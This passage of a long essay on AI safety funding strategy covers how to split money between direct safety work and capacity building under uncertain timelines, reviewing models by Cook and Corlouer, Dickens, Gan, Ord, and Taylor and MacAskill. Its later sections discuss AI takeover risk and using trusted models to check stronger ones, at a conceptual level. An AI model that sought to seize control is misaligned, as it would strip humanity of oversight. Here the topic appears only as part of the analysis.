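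A plan made for the mixture will do at least as well as either of these, but not much better. Even a funder who knew in advance which view was right would average only 0.193 in the money model and 0.176 in the capacity model. With equal weights, the best compromise beats the Metaculus plan by at most 10% in the money model and 6% in the capacity model. The gain is small partly because the Metaculus plan is itself a compromise. It spends something every year, and its timeline already includes a 25% chance of AGI by 2030.

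Small changes of mind matter even less. Cook found little or no gain from updating the plan when the weight on the short view moved by less than ten percentage points, and very little when it moved between 40% and 60%. Small changes in the weight also made little difference to the one-off split with logarithmic returns. A funder near the middle therefore doesn't need to settle on an exact weight.

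In the money model, however, a small change in the weight on the short view could change the plan a lot, with much more spending in the early years. The S-curve is a likely cause. A funder can spend heavily now to reach the steep part of the curve soon, or save and reach it later, but a plan halfway between might never reach it. As the weight on the short view rises, the best plan may therefore jump from one approach to the other. The two approaches are equally good at that point, so a funder slightly on the wrong side of it loses little. The jumps may also be partly due to the calculation method, which sometimes finds a good plan instead of the best one.

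In both models, the funder builds capacity and does some direct work at the same time, then shifts towards direct work as AGI becomes more likely. Effort is always split between the two, usually unevenly. This is true even in the money model, where the jumps come from the same kind of increasing returns that made it best to fund only one project when both had a minimum size.

If both timelines in Cook's test are log-normal, as in the original model, the most likely year is about 2025 in the short one and about 2026 in the other, so their mixture has one peak and a long tail, unlike the two-peaked belief in the funder's problem. A funder whose belief has a valley in the 2030s would have more reason to concentrate direct work before the valley and rebuild capacity during it, as in the illustration with two periods of risk. Nobody seems to have run the full model for such a belief.

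In 2022 the division between the two views also made less practical difference than it might have. Cook thought the community was spending too little of its capacity even for the Metaculus timeline, so spending somewhat more made sense on either view. Cook added that some crunching builds capacity too, since people who practise working under pressure will be better at it later.

### When the best plan is to wait

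*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) uses a simpler model. In the model, donors choose once per decade how much of their money to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. Making AGI safe requires an unknown total amount of research. If donors haven't funded enough by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies. If they have, humanity survives and they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

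With a median AI timeline of about thirty years, spending should peak at around 3% of capital a year. With a median of ten years, donors should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards. With a median of a hundred years, they should spend nothing for the first fifty years and then about 1% a year. Dickens concluded that shorter timelines justify faster spending, and that this intuition doesn't come from misunderstanding compound growth.

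Dickens's donors sometimes wait and spend nothing, while Cook and Corlouer's funder always spends something. The main reason is how each model turns money into research. Dickens assumed that donors could convert any sum into research instantly and with no loss of efficiency, so they lose nothing by waiting a decade and then paying for all the work. In Cook and Corlouer's models, skipping a year means less research overall, because spending twice as much the next year doesn't buy twice as much research. Their assumption is more realistic for a field that has to recruit and train people, but it could be too strong if AI systems end up doing most of the research and donors can simply buy more of them.

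Dickens also tried the model on labour, after a reader asked how much of it should go into capacity building instead of direct research. His example assumed that the field has 1% of the labour it will probably need, capacity building returns 20% a year and the median date is 2050. The best allocation in the model was all capacity building until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour on research. This version treats people who do research as used up, so Dickens tried again with researchers who stay in the field, except for 3% who leave each year. Over a decade, ten researchers would become about seven, whereas ten people building capacity would become 62. The best allocation was still all capacity building for the first three decades, but Dickens wasn't sure the change had captured the problem correctly.

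Three decades without direct research would be a poor plan for a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI in the next five years. The example assumes only a small chance of AGI that soon, and it starts with so little of the labour needed that early research would be unlikely to suffice anyway. It illustrates well what someone certain of the late scenario might do.

Dickens also gave some value to money left over after AGI, which is a reason to save. In an earlier version of the model, that money had no value and the optimal spending rate was much higher. If investments earned little and AGI was close, donors would spend their whole remaining budget at one point, usually in the decade of greatest risk or just before it. A reader preferred the earlier version because survival matters far more than how much money donors have afterwards. Dickens replied that getting the same qualitative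 answer even when money had other uses was stronger evidence that timelines matter.

People still disagree about how valuable money will be after AGI. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025), a biologist asked whether to give faster. In the discussion, one commenter argued that AI could make human labour nearly worthless and capital more valuable, with billions of people in need of help. Cook thought capital probably wouldn't be useful, because AI will have disempowered or killed people, or the world will be too strange for money to work as it does now. This view favours giving faster and supports the assumption in Cook and Corlouer's models that only success counts.

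### How far to trust the numbers

Cook and Corlouer's models have around 40 inputs, nearly all of them guesses. Cook reported spending at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". Both researchers published the code and urged readers to enter their own numbers.

The paper's funding figures, from October 2022, went out of date the next month, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. They put the effective altruism community's wealth at $32.3 billion, including $17 billion that belonged to FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The paper assumed that about 15% of the total, or at least $4 billion, was for AI safety. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the same share would be $2.3 billion, and growth since 2015 would fall from about 21% a year to 6 or 7%. In the paper's tests, halving the starting money lowered the value of the best plan from 0.317 to 0.219. Less money and slower growth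 also lower the recommended rate of spending, though in the slow-growth tests it stayed above the community's actual rate.

They thought the model's biggest weakness was that it left out research by anyone else. If universities and AI companies will do most of the necessary work over the next thirty years, a funder's own contribution matters less in the late scenario, and saving for it is less attractive. If they'll do very little, the model is roughly right. Treating all donors as one funder causes a related problem, because a real donor controls only part of the money and others may respond to what it does. Trammell wasn't sure the simplification was close enough to reality, and advised anyone using the model to check its details very carefully.

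The models also assume that the date of AGI affects a funder's chance of making a difference only through preparedness. Adding a chance that AGI will go well or badly whatever anyone does doesn't change the best schedule, provided that chance is the same whenever AGI arrives. If it differs between early and late AGI, the schedule should change. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats such differences separately from the probability of each date.

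To rely less on single guesses, Cook later drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges and looked for simple spending rules that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These results came from few samples, and Cook thought the rates were lower than they would otherwise be because the model allowed for last-minute spending. Still, they are probably a better guide than the 35% in the table, which applies only if someone is confident both that safety is hard and that AGI is close.

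### Newer work on timing

Cook hoped to write an updated version of the model that assumed less money and shorter timelines and included Trammell's corrections, but none seems to have appeared. The closest recent work, the economist Li Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), covers a much shorter period. It models 18 months in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. During that time, a company divides its computing power among safety research, research on more capable AI, and customers.

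If a company takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, safety's share relative to customers' should be largest at the beginning. In a scenario where going at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, this lowers the chance to 51%. The percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from data.

Gan's result seems to contradict the case for saving until AGI is near, but the models assume the danger comes at different times. In Cook and Corlouer's models, the danger comes only on the day AGI arrives, so finishing research five years early gives no extra protection. In Gan's model, the company is in danger throughout the 18 months, so whatever it learns in the first month makes every later month safer. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, that is a reason to do direct work earlier than Cook and Corlouer's models suggest.

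Waiting still has an advantage when computing power is growing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a plan called "learn-then-replay", in which a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have followed. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts development a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to keep to the original path. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. Later safety research may also be more productive and have less time to go out of date, but it can't protect against dangers that have already passed.

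Neither of Gan's papers accounts for uncertainty about when this period will begin. They could help a company decide what to do once it begins, but they don't address how a funder should prepare while both start dates are still possible.

Less formal arguments have moved towards spending sooner. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* addresses shareholders in leading AI companies who plan to give some of the money to AI safety. It estimates that the community holds tens of billions of dollars, mostly in assets that are hard to sell, and spends a few percent of that each year. Much of this wealth may soon become easier to sell, so a dollar given now should matter more than one given later, when money will be plentiful. A donation can also compound, because an organisation funded now can grow and make good use of more money later. In terms of Cook and Corlouer's second model, the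 donor exchanges one kind of growing capacity for another.

The main reply is that donors will know more in a year. One commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose a dollar given to a favourite project now does as much good as $1.70 given to it next year. Because the donor might find something better by then, $1.40 that can go anywhere next year may be as good as $1.70 tied to that project. The donor should then wait if the money is likely to grow by more than 40%, rather than the 70% required without the chance to learn. Another commenter answered that much of what donors learn next year will come from projects funded this year.

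## How the plan changes as years pass without transformative AI

Each year without transformative AI lowers the probability a funder should give the soon scenario, because AI was much more likely to arrive that year if that scenario was true. How fast the plan should change depends on how the soon scenario's probability is spread over the years.

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance, within a scenario, that AI still hasn't arrived after *t* years. A funder who starts with weight *p* on the soon scenario should, after *t* quiet years, have the weight

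$w(t) = \dfrac{p\,S_{\text{soon}}(t)}{p\,S_{\text{soon}}(t) + (1-p)\,S_{\text{late}}(t)}$

and the hazard rate for the whole mixture is the average of the two scenarios' hazard rates, using the current weights:

$h(t) = w(t)\,h_{\text{soon}}(t) + \big(1-w(t)\big)\,h_{\text{late}}(t)$

Years without transformative AI lower *w*, but the hazard rate within the soon scenario may be rising as they pass, so the combined hazard can go up or down.

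### A window that closes

Suppose the soon and late scenarios start out equally likely, AI in the soon scenario is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, and the late scenario begins well after that. Each of the five years then starts with a 10% chance. Four years without transformative AI rule out 40 of the 100 percentage points, leaving 10 for the fifth year and 50 for the late scenario. The probability of the soon scenario has then fallen from 50% to 10/60, or about 17%. But the hazard rate, which is the chance that AI arrives in the coming year given that it hasn't yet, has risen from 10% to 17%, because the fifth year is the only one left in the soon scenario. If that year also passes without transformative AI, the hazard rate drops to zero until the late scenario begins.

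AI can become less likely to come soon but more likely to come next year, which may seem odd. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave 61 students problems of the same kind. In one, a letter has an 80% chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. With each empty drawer, the letter becomes less likely to be in the desk at all but more likely to be in the next drawer. Only 12 students got both directions right, and none gave the right numbers.

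More students succeeded when the researchers drew ten drawers, two of them locked. The funder can also picture ten drawers, five that can be opened one per year and five that stay locked until the late scenario. After four drawers turn out to be empty, six are left, and the funder can open only one of them this year.

### Two constant rates

Now suppose the funder is unsure whether AI has a hazard rate of 20% a year or 2% a year, again at even odds, and neither rate ever changes. The combined hazard starts at 11%. After ten quiet years,

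$w(10) = \dfrac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{-0.2}} \approx 14\%$

and the hazard has fallen to about 4.6%. (These are continuous rates, like interest that compounds at every moment. With one draw a year at 20% or 2%, the weight would be 12% and the hazard 4.1%.)

Falk and colleagues describe a similar search, in which a drunk man tries the keys on a ring but forgets which ones he has tried. He never runs out of keys to try, so each failure makes it less likely that he has the right ring and that his next try will succeed.

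| Quiet years | Closing window: weight on soon | Closing window: hazard | Constant rates: weight on fast | Constant rates: hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 50% | 11% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 41% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% | 33% | 7.9% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 29% | 7.2% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 14% | 4.6% |

The mathematics of the constant rates also appears in economics. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how much a benefit in the distant future, such as a milder climate, is worth today if nobody knows the right interest rate. He proposed averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth now under each rate) rather than the rates themselves. The discount factors for high rates shrink fastest, so those rates count for less in the average the further away the benefit is, and the effective rate falls towards the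 lowest possible one.

A chance of survival works like a discount factor. As *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) explains, a reward that you have a 60% chance of receiving is worth 60% of its full value. For two constant hazard rates, Weitzman's equation for the decline becomes

$\dfrac{dh}{dt} = -\,w\,(1-w)\,(h_{\text{fast}}-h_{\text{slow}})^2$

which is never positive. The hazard falls fastest when the funder is most unsure which rate is true. With the closing window, the hazard inside the soon scenario rises quickly enough to outweigh this effect.

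Funders can greatly undervalue slow projects if they average the possible rates of AI arrival instead of the chances of no arrival that those rates imply. If the annual rate is equally likely to be 20% or 2%, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived in thirty years is 28%. A funder who used the average rate of 11% throughout would get 4%, and would undervalue a project that produces results in thirty years by a factor of about seven.

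### When to switch

With a closing window, the funder should become more willing to pay for quick direct work as the years pass. A team that keeps safeguards up to date for the newest models is more likely to be needed in year five than in year one. But a three-year research project started in year four can't finish in time for the soon scenario, so the funder should turn it down unless it would also help later. Slow capacity building looks better each year, because the chance of it being ready in time rises from 50% to 83%. So the funder can fund urgent work until the window closes, then review the plan and switch almost entirely to capacity building.

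With constant rates, no date stands out as the time to switch. A sole funder with logarithmic returns should give direct work a share of spending equal to the weight on the fast scenario, which is 50% now, 29% after five quiet years and 14% after ten. A small funder, whose returns are nearly constant, should still move all its money at once. If a dollar of direct work does three times as much good in the fast scenario as a dollar of capacity building does in the slow one, the small funder should switch when the weight on the fast scenario falls to 25%, after about six years. If it does ten times as much, the switch should come after about thirteen years.

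The funder won't learn from quiet years which of these beliefs is right until rather late. After two years the weights are 37.5% and 41%, too close to tell apart in practice. The funder therefore has to choose between the beliefs by asking why AI might come soon. If its early arrival depends on a burst of growth in computing power that can't last, a window that closes fits better. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, a constant rate fits better.

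### What a sprint can cost

A funder who expects the probability of transformative AI to fall after the early peak may decide to concentrate on direct safety work now and build capacity later. This plan can fail even if the funder's beliefs are right, because the direct work may use up resources needed to build capacity.

Money is the simplest case. Suppose the funder spends a fixed share of its capital at the start of each year and the rest grows at 8.5%, the long-run rate in Cook and Corlouer's model. If it spends a fifth each year, $10 million becomes $4.9 million after five years, which can still pay for a good deal of training. If it spends half, less than $500,000 is left.

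If much of the reserve is in AI companies' shares, it may lose value in the late scenario, just when the funder wants to start building capacity. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a financial wreck orders of magnitude larger than the collapse of FTX, though it also says effective altruism's funding won't dry up. I am less confident of that for donors whose wealth comes from AI.

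Staff can also burn out. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that worried people re-evaluate that year, and warns that frightening scenarios with close dates may be exhausting them. One person who had believed the dates in *AI 2027* replied that their forecast had lengthened by about a year over the past year, and that this had been a psychological relief. The relief may not have lasted, since the *AI 2027* forecasters shortened their forecasts to 2027 again in November 2026. A team that rests whenever forecasts lengthen may have to return to intense work a few months later.

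A missed date can also damage the field's credibility. Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that academics may mean a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the date when they can start complaining. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many news outlets reported the illustrative scenario in *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction. *What happens if we have another AI winter* adds that well-funded opponents of AI safety would repeat every failed forecast. It still recommends preparing for AGI by 2030.

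This loss would fall entirely on the late scenario, where the funder is counting on growth. If distrust made recruiting so much harder that the growth multiple *G* fell from 4 to 2, each dollar of capacity building would yield half as much. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. It could be smaller than people fear, because sceptics make wrong forecasts too. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* criticises well-known forecasters for past predictions that gave dates too early. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than actually occurred. The superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical events, were furthest off.

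Ord advises against saying things that would discredit the field if transformative AI came late. A funder can follow this advice and still act urgently by giving a probability for each period instead of naming a single year.

The hardest loss to avoid comes from the delay itself, because some capacity takes many years to build. In 2009 Ord helped launch Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and it took 17 years to pass 10,000 members. A movement that grows by 10% a year and starts five years late will be 38% smaller at every later date than if it had started on time, unless growth levels off and it catches up. Its founders can't make up the difference with a larger budget if they lack experienced people.

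Ord doesn't think the chance of early AI is a strong reason to put off such projects. He gives a one-in-five chance that AI arrives within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. The funder puts the chance of AI within five years at one in two, so the same book keeps only half its expected value. Even then, a slow project is still the best choice if it was more than twice as good as the alternatives before this discount.

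A pure sprint is therefore risky even for someone who is fairly sure the window will close. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, but also if it has no fallback in case the crucial events take longer. In an interview with the podcast host Wiblin, Ord similarly advised governments to hedge against early AI while also building institutions and treaties that may take many years.

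### Evidence that comes before the window closes

The funder can also learn from how AI is progressing. To update on news, the funder multiplies the odds of the soon scenario by how many times likelier the news was under that scenario than under the late one. After four quiet years with a closing window, the odds of the soon scenario are one to five. News that was five times as likely under the soon scenario would bring the odds back to even, and the funder would then put the chance of transformative AI in the coming year at 50%.

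METR's report on Anthropic is the most important recent example. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR found that the models' combined test score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right, AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

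Nine months earlier, progress had looked slow by the same standard. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The two comparisons measure different things, so the change is smaller than it looks, but both show how to test a dated forecast long before the date.

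METR's report should move the funder less if it would also be unsurprising in the late scenario. Current methods could double the speed of progress on tasks with clear answers and still lack something essential. If the report was only twice as likely in the soon scenario as in the late one, it would raise the weight on the soon scenario from 50% to 67%. Two years without transformative AI at the start of a five-year window would then lower that weight to 55%, and two and a half years would return it to 50%.

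Some indicators are better than others. Lifland and colleagues had relied on the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knows what length would mean that AI can replace human programmers, or whether any finite length would. In August, they added two more indicators to their model, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers.

Todd's forecast from March 2025 suggests a test for the late scenario. Todd expected four drivers of progress to keep working through 2028: training on more data and compute, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and building them into agents. So far, all four have. If one stopped working while companies were still adding compute quickly, that would be good evidence that current methods fall short. Slow progress after compute growth slowed would be much weaker evidence.

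Regular reviews make it easier to act on such signs. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter, but its second-quarter update for 2026 came out in mid-August, partly because the group was rushing to publish other work. A funder in the middle of a sprint will also be tempted to postpone reviews, so it should set the dates in advance.

### If nobody knows when the window closes

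The switch looks simple because the funder knows the window closes after exactly five years. In reality, the closing date depends on when growth in computing power and research staff slows, and companies may find ways to delay that slowdown.

Suppose instead that the window is equally likely to last five years or ten. After five years without transformative AI, the soon scenario still has a 20% probability, and the hazard falls from 12% to 4% a year rather than to zero. A funder who stopped all direct work at that point would be unprepared for the soon scenario. The more uncertain the window's length, the more gradually the hazard falls, and the more the best plan resembles the one for constant rates.

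The 80,000 Hours forecast gives a similar result. If its probabilities are spread evenly within each period, and the last 30% over three decades, the chance that transformative AI arrives in the coming year, if it hasn't already, is 18% at the start of 2029. That chance falls to 8% in 2030, rises to 14% by 2035 and drops to 3% in 2036. Someone with this forecast should cut back on direct work in 2030 but keep a substantial programme for several more years.

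It can help to time changes to the plan by a measure other than years. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* treats the history of AI as a series of failed trials, each of which lowers the chance that the next will succeed. Its central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 is far below most current forecasts, but the method is still useful. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that a trial can be a calendar year or a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system.

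If compute quadruples in a year, that year contains about 139 trials, compared with about 41 if compute grows by 50%. A year without transformative AI at roughly today's growth rate is therefore as informative as more than three such years at 50% growth. The funder should tie the review to compute growth as well as the date. If compute is still quadrupling every year in 2031, it is too early to switch. If growth has fallen to 50% by 2029 and transformative AI hasn't arrived, the funder should switch sooner than planned.

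## Whether work counts for more if AI comes soon

Two funders can agree on every date and still disagree about what to fund, because a unit of effort may do more good in one scenario than in the other. A scenario's leverage is how much good a unit of effort does if that scenario is the true one, leaving aside how probable it is. In the funder's problem, leverage multiplies the two probabilities:

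$V(x) = p\,L_{\text{soon}}\,f(x) + (1-p)\,L_{\text{late}}\,f\big(G(1-x)\big)$

The best split depends only on the ratio of the two leverages, ℓ = *L*(soon)/*L*(late). All the earlier results still hold if the funder replaces *p* with

$q = \dfrac{p\,\ell}{p\,\ell + 1 - p}$

which is the same as multiplying the odds of the soon scenario by ℓ. If *p* is 0.5 and ℓ is 3, the funder should plan as if the soon scenario had a 75% chance, while still believing that it has 50%. Someone who shares Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years needs an ℓ of 4 just to bring the two scenarios level.

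It is easy to count the same advantage twice. If the returns curve already accounts for other people's spending and *G* accounts for growth, ℓ should cover only the remaining factors, such as how much risk there is to remove and how good the future will be if the work succeeds. Keeping these factors separate also matters because each new grant shrinks an advantage that comes from neglect but doesn't change the value of the future.

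### Reasons to expect more leverage soon

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued for the soon scenario in the first comment under Ord's essay on the EA Forum. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. The 50% figure matches the funder's *p*, though full automation of AI research would probably come somewhat before transformative AI. If the two scenarios are equally likely, which one matters more depends only on leverage.

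Those odds had recently risen. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, up from around 15%, and warned that these guesses were unstable.

One of Greenblatt's reasons is that the soon scenario is more neglected. Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model measures neglect by comparing the total resources for each problem. The difference is large even if the field never grows. Suppose everyone in the field works only on the soon scenario for five years and then, if AI hasn't arrived, only on the late one for twenty-five. The late scenario still gets five times as much work.

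Another argument is based on nearsightedness. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work better. They know which companies are likely to build it and roughly how. People in AI safety also have more influence over today's leading companies, where many of them work, than they would have over a government project or a Chinese one.

Greenblatt also expects people to think better about the near future than the distant future. Psychologists distinguish a "near mode" of thought, which is concrete and practical, from a "far mode", which is abstract and more prone to wishful thinking. Someone planning for 2028, for example, has to name the people who will carry out the plan. Greenblatt does not measure this benefit.

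The last reason is that AI is probably more dangerous if it comes early, partly because progress is likely to be faster once it arrives. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considers the point at which a leading company would be better off dismissing all its human AI researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. If that point comes before 2035, Greenblatt's median estimate is that AI will outperform top experts about 1.75 years later. If the first point comes as early as mid-2028, the expected wait is shorter, which leaves less time to fix mistakes.

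Work doesn't always do more good when the danger is greater, though. If the chance of success *P* follows an S-shaped curve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's models, an extra unit of preparedness raises *P* by an amount proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is largest when *P* is 50%. If the risk of disaster is 40% in the soon scenario and 10% in the late one, these products are 0.24 and 0.09, so a unit of work does 2.7 times as much good in the soon scenario. If the risk in the soon scenario is 95% and the late risk is still 10%, the soon product falls to 0.05, and a unit of work does about half as much good there as in the late scenario.

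Delaney calls the two attitudes "firefighting" and "playing to your outs". Firefighting suits people who think disaster is unlikely overall, since most of the risk comes from unusually early AI. Playing to your outs suits those who think disaster is very likely, since humanity's best chances may lie in the cases where AI takes longer. Greenblatt's argument from danger therefore works best for someone who thinks early AI would be dangerous without being nearly hopeless.

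After weighing these and other points, Delaney leaned slightly towards shorter timelines and suggested focusing on the 30th percentile of one's forecast. If that date splits the leverage-weighted probability in half, work must have on average about 2.3 times (70 divided by 30) as much leverage if AI comes before it as if AI comes after.

AI can also come too soon for anyone to do much about it. One person who replied to Daniel Kokotajlo's *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (2020) expected to have little influence on AI that arrived within four years, and so gave more weight to dates between four and twenty-five years away. Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and could reason the same way.

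Capacity building could still be worthwhile even if work counts for more when AI comes soon. In another comment, Greenblatt argued that people should do more to build the community concerned with the very long-run future, and singled out retreats as underfunded. A retreat that changes someone's career this year could help even if AI arrives in 2030.

### Three dates and two kinds of benefit

In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill examined whether short timelines have higher leverage. They compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

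In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the AI, mostly through better software, and progress is rapid. The world still looks much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no large American government investment in safety research. The AI safety community is rich because of its stakes in AI companies, but it can't usefully spend most of the money in time.

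By 2035, China might be ahead, especially if it has learned to make its own advanced chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leaders. Governments and businesses will have had almost a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's, and progress after automation is probably slower. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, progress is probably slower still, and safety researchers may have a long time to use human-level AI. The funder's late scenario is about a decade later.

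Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from making it less likely that AI systems seize control from humanity. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if they don't, for instance by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the total gain as

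$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$

where *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). The subscript *b* marks the values without the action and *x* the values with it. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

If *P* is 80% and *K* is 0.2, raising *P* by one percentage point adds 0.002, and raising *K* by 0.01 adds 0.008. Preventing takeover is worth more if the future it saves is better, and improving the future is worth more if takeover is less likely. Arguments about leverage often ignore these dependencies and compare only how much risk people can remove at each date.

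### What a future without takeover is worth

To estimate *K*, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that humanity must avoid four kinds of failure to reach them. Both authors guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given that humanity had already avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
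|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of under 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
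| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor calculated her first number from each country's chance of gaining a lead large enough to dominate the world and the risk that a tiny group would then take control. For 2027, she gave China a 10% chance of such a lead and a 50% risk of takeover, and the United States an 85% chance and a 22% risk. Together these make an overall risk of about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding a takeover. For 2045, she lowered the American risk to 7%, because slower progress gives people more time to prevent a coup, but raised China's chance of such a lead to 50%.

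Taylor values the 2035 future at 1.29 times the 2027 one and 1.93 times the 2045 one. MacAskill's ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by more than 1.29 points using Taylor's ratio, or 1.54 using MacAskill's.

The 1.93 ratio seems to be a miscalculation, because multiplying Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 gives 0.157, not 0.14. Using 0.157 lowers the ratio to about 1.75 but doesn't change the order of the dates.

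A larger problem is that nearly all the differences come from the third and fourth rows. If those two rows were the same for every date, all four ratios would lie between 1.04 and 1.10. Taylor called her numbers for these rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was particularly unsure about the fourth. Both rows depend partly on how much influence China will have, and on whether an open society would produce better values than a state that controls information. MacAskill thought an open society probably would, but also saw a case for state control if AI floods the world with persuasive falsehoods.

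Taylor and MacAskill acknowledged that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 future first. They had expected the future to be worth more if AI came later, and changed their minds mainly because they realised how much China's influence might grow. They considered the numbers less important than the idea that people should ask what a future without takeover is worth, as well as how likely it is.

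These ratios also depend on the assumption about near-best futures. Someone who cares mainly about preventing takeover, and thinks the alternatives to it are about equally good, should set all the ratios to 1 and compare dates only by how much risk a unit of work removes.

For the funder, the closest comparison is between AI arriving in 2027 and AI arriving in 2045. The two futures are almost equally valuable on MacAskill's numbers. On Taylor's, the 2027 future is worth 1.5 times as much as the 2045 one, or 1.3 times with the corrected product. Both ratios are well below the 2.7 that came from assuming a 40% risk in one scenario and 10% in the other.

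### Who should aim at which date

Taylor and MacAskill thought researchers and policymakers who already know the field well could plausibly reduce risk by 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario than in the 2035 one. These people should therefore focus on short timelines. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, and people trying to improve the future beyond preventing takeover should tentatively focus on dates like 2045.

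Their advice to funders assumes that skilled people, not money, will be scarce if AI comes soon. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well with little time to start projects or train anyone. With more time, a community that grows by 10–25% a year, as effective altruism has, would become two to six times as large in eight years. Slower progress might also give funders a long period in which they could use AI systems as researchers, and AI labour is much easier to buy in bulk than human labour. But governments and other donors would have had longer to act, so the best opportunities might be gone.

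This advice fits the community as a whole better than it fits a funder with $10 million in cash, who can easily spend it within a year. That money would add little if richer donors were already funding every good project. But much of their wealth is still hard to sell, so a grant to the team that tests today's models could help a lot.

The advice on improving the future rests instead on the chance of takeover. Taylor and MacAskill think takeover is less likely if AI comes later, because more people will have worked on preventing it and because slower progress gives developers time to use weaker, trusted models to check stronger ones. Improvements to the future are then less likely to be lost to a takeover. But if the chance of avoiding takeover is already 80% in the 2027 scenario, a later arrival can raise it by a factor of at most 1.25, to 100%. The factor can exceed 2 only for someone who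 thinks early takeover is more likely than not.

They were also unsure whether people could improve the future more at later dates. By then, people would understand the problems better and have more resources, but would probably have less influence over whoever is building the AI. Greenblatt considers this kind of work the best counterargument to focusing on short timelines, but doubts that it should take up a large share of effort or that it has more leverage later.

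The funder's late scenario assumes a new paradigm, which raises a further doubt. Current models learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make them unusually easy to align. A system that learned only by winning strategy games might be much harder to align. If AI in the late scenario is like that, takeover could be more likely there than in the soon scenario, which would give work on improving the future an advantage in the soon scenario.

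The advice has also changed as time has passed. Taylor and MacAskill thought that work against takeover had the most leverage if AI was two to ten years away. The end of 2027 was almost two years away when they published, but by December 2026 it was only about thirteen months away, well below that range. Lifland and colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, think companies are not on track to align it and call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If they're right about the date, a three-year research project has hardly any leverage, while work that buys time may have a lot.

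### A tilt for some funders and a switch for others

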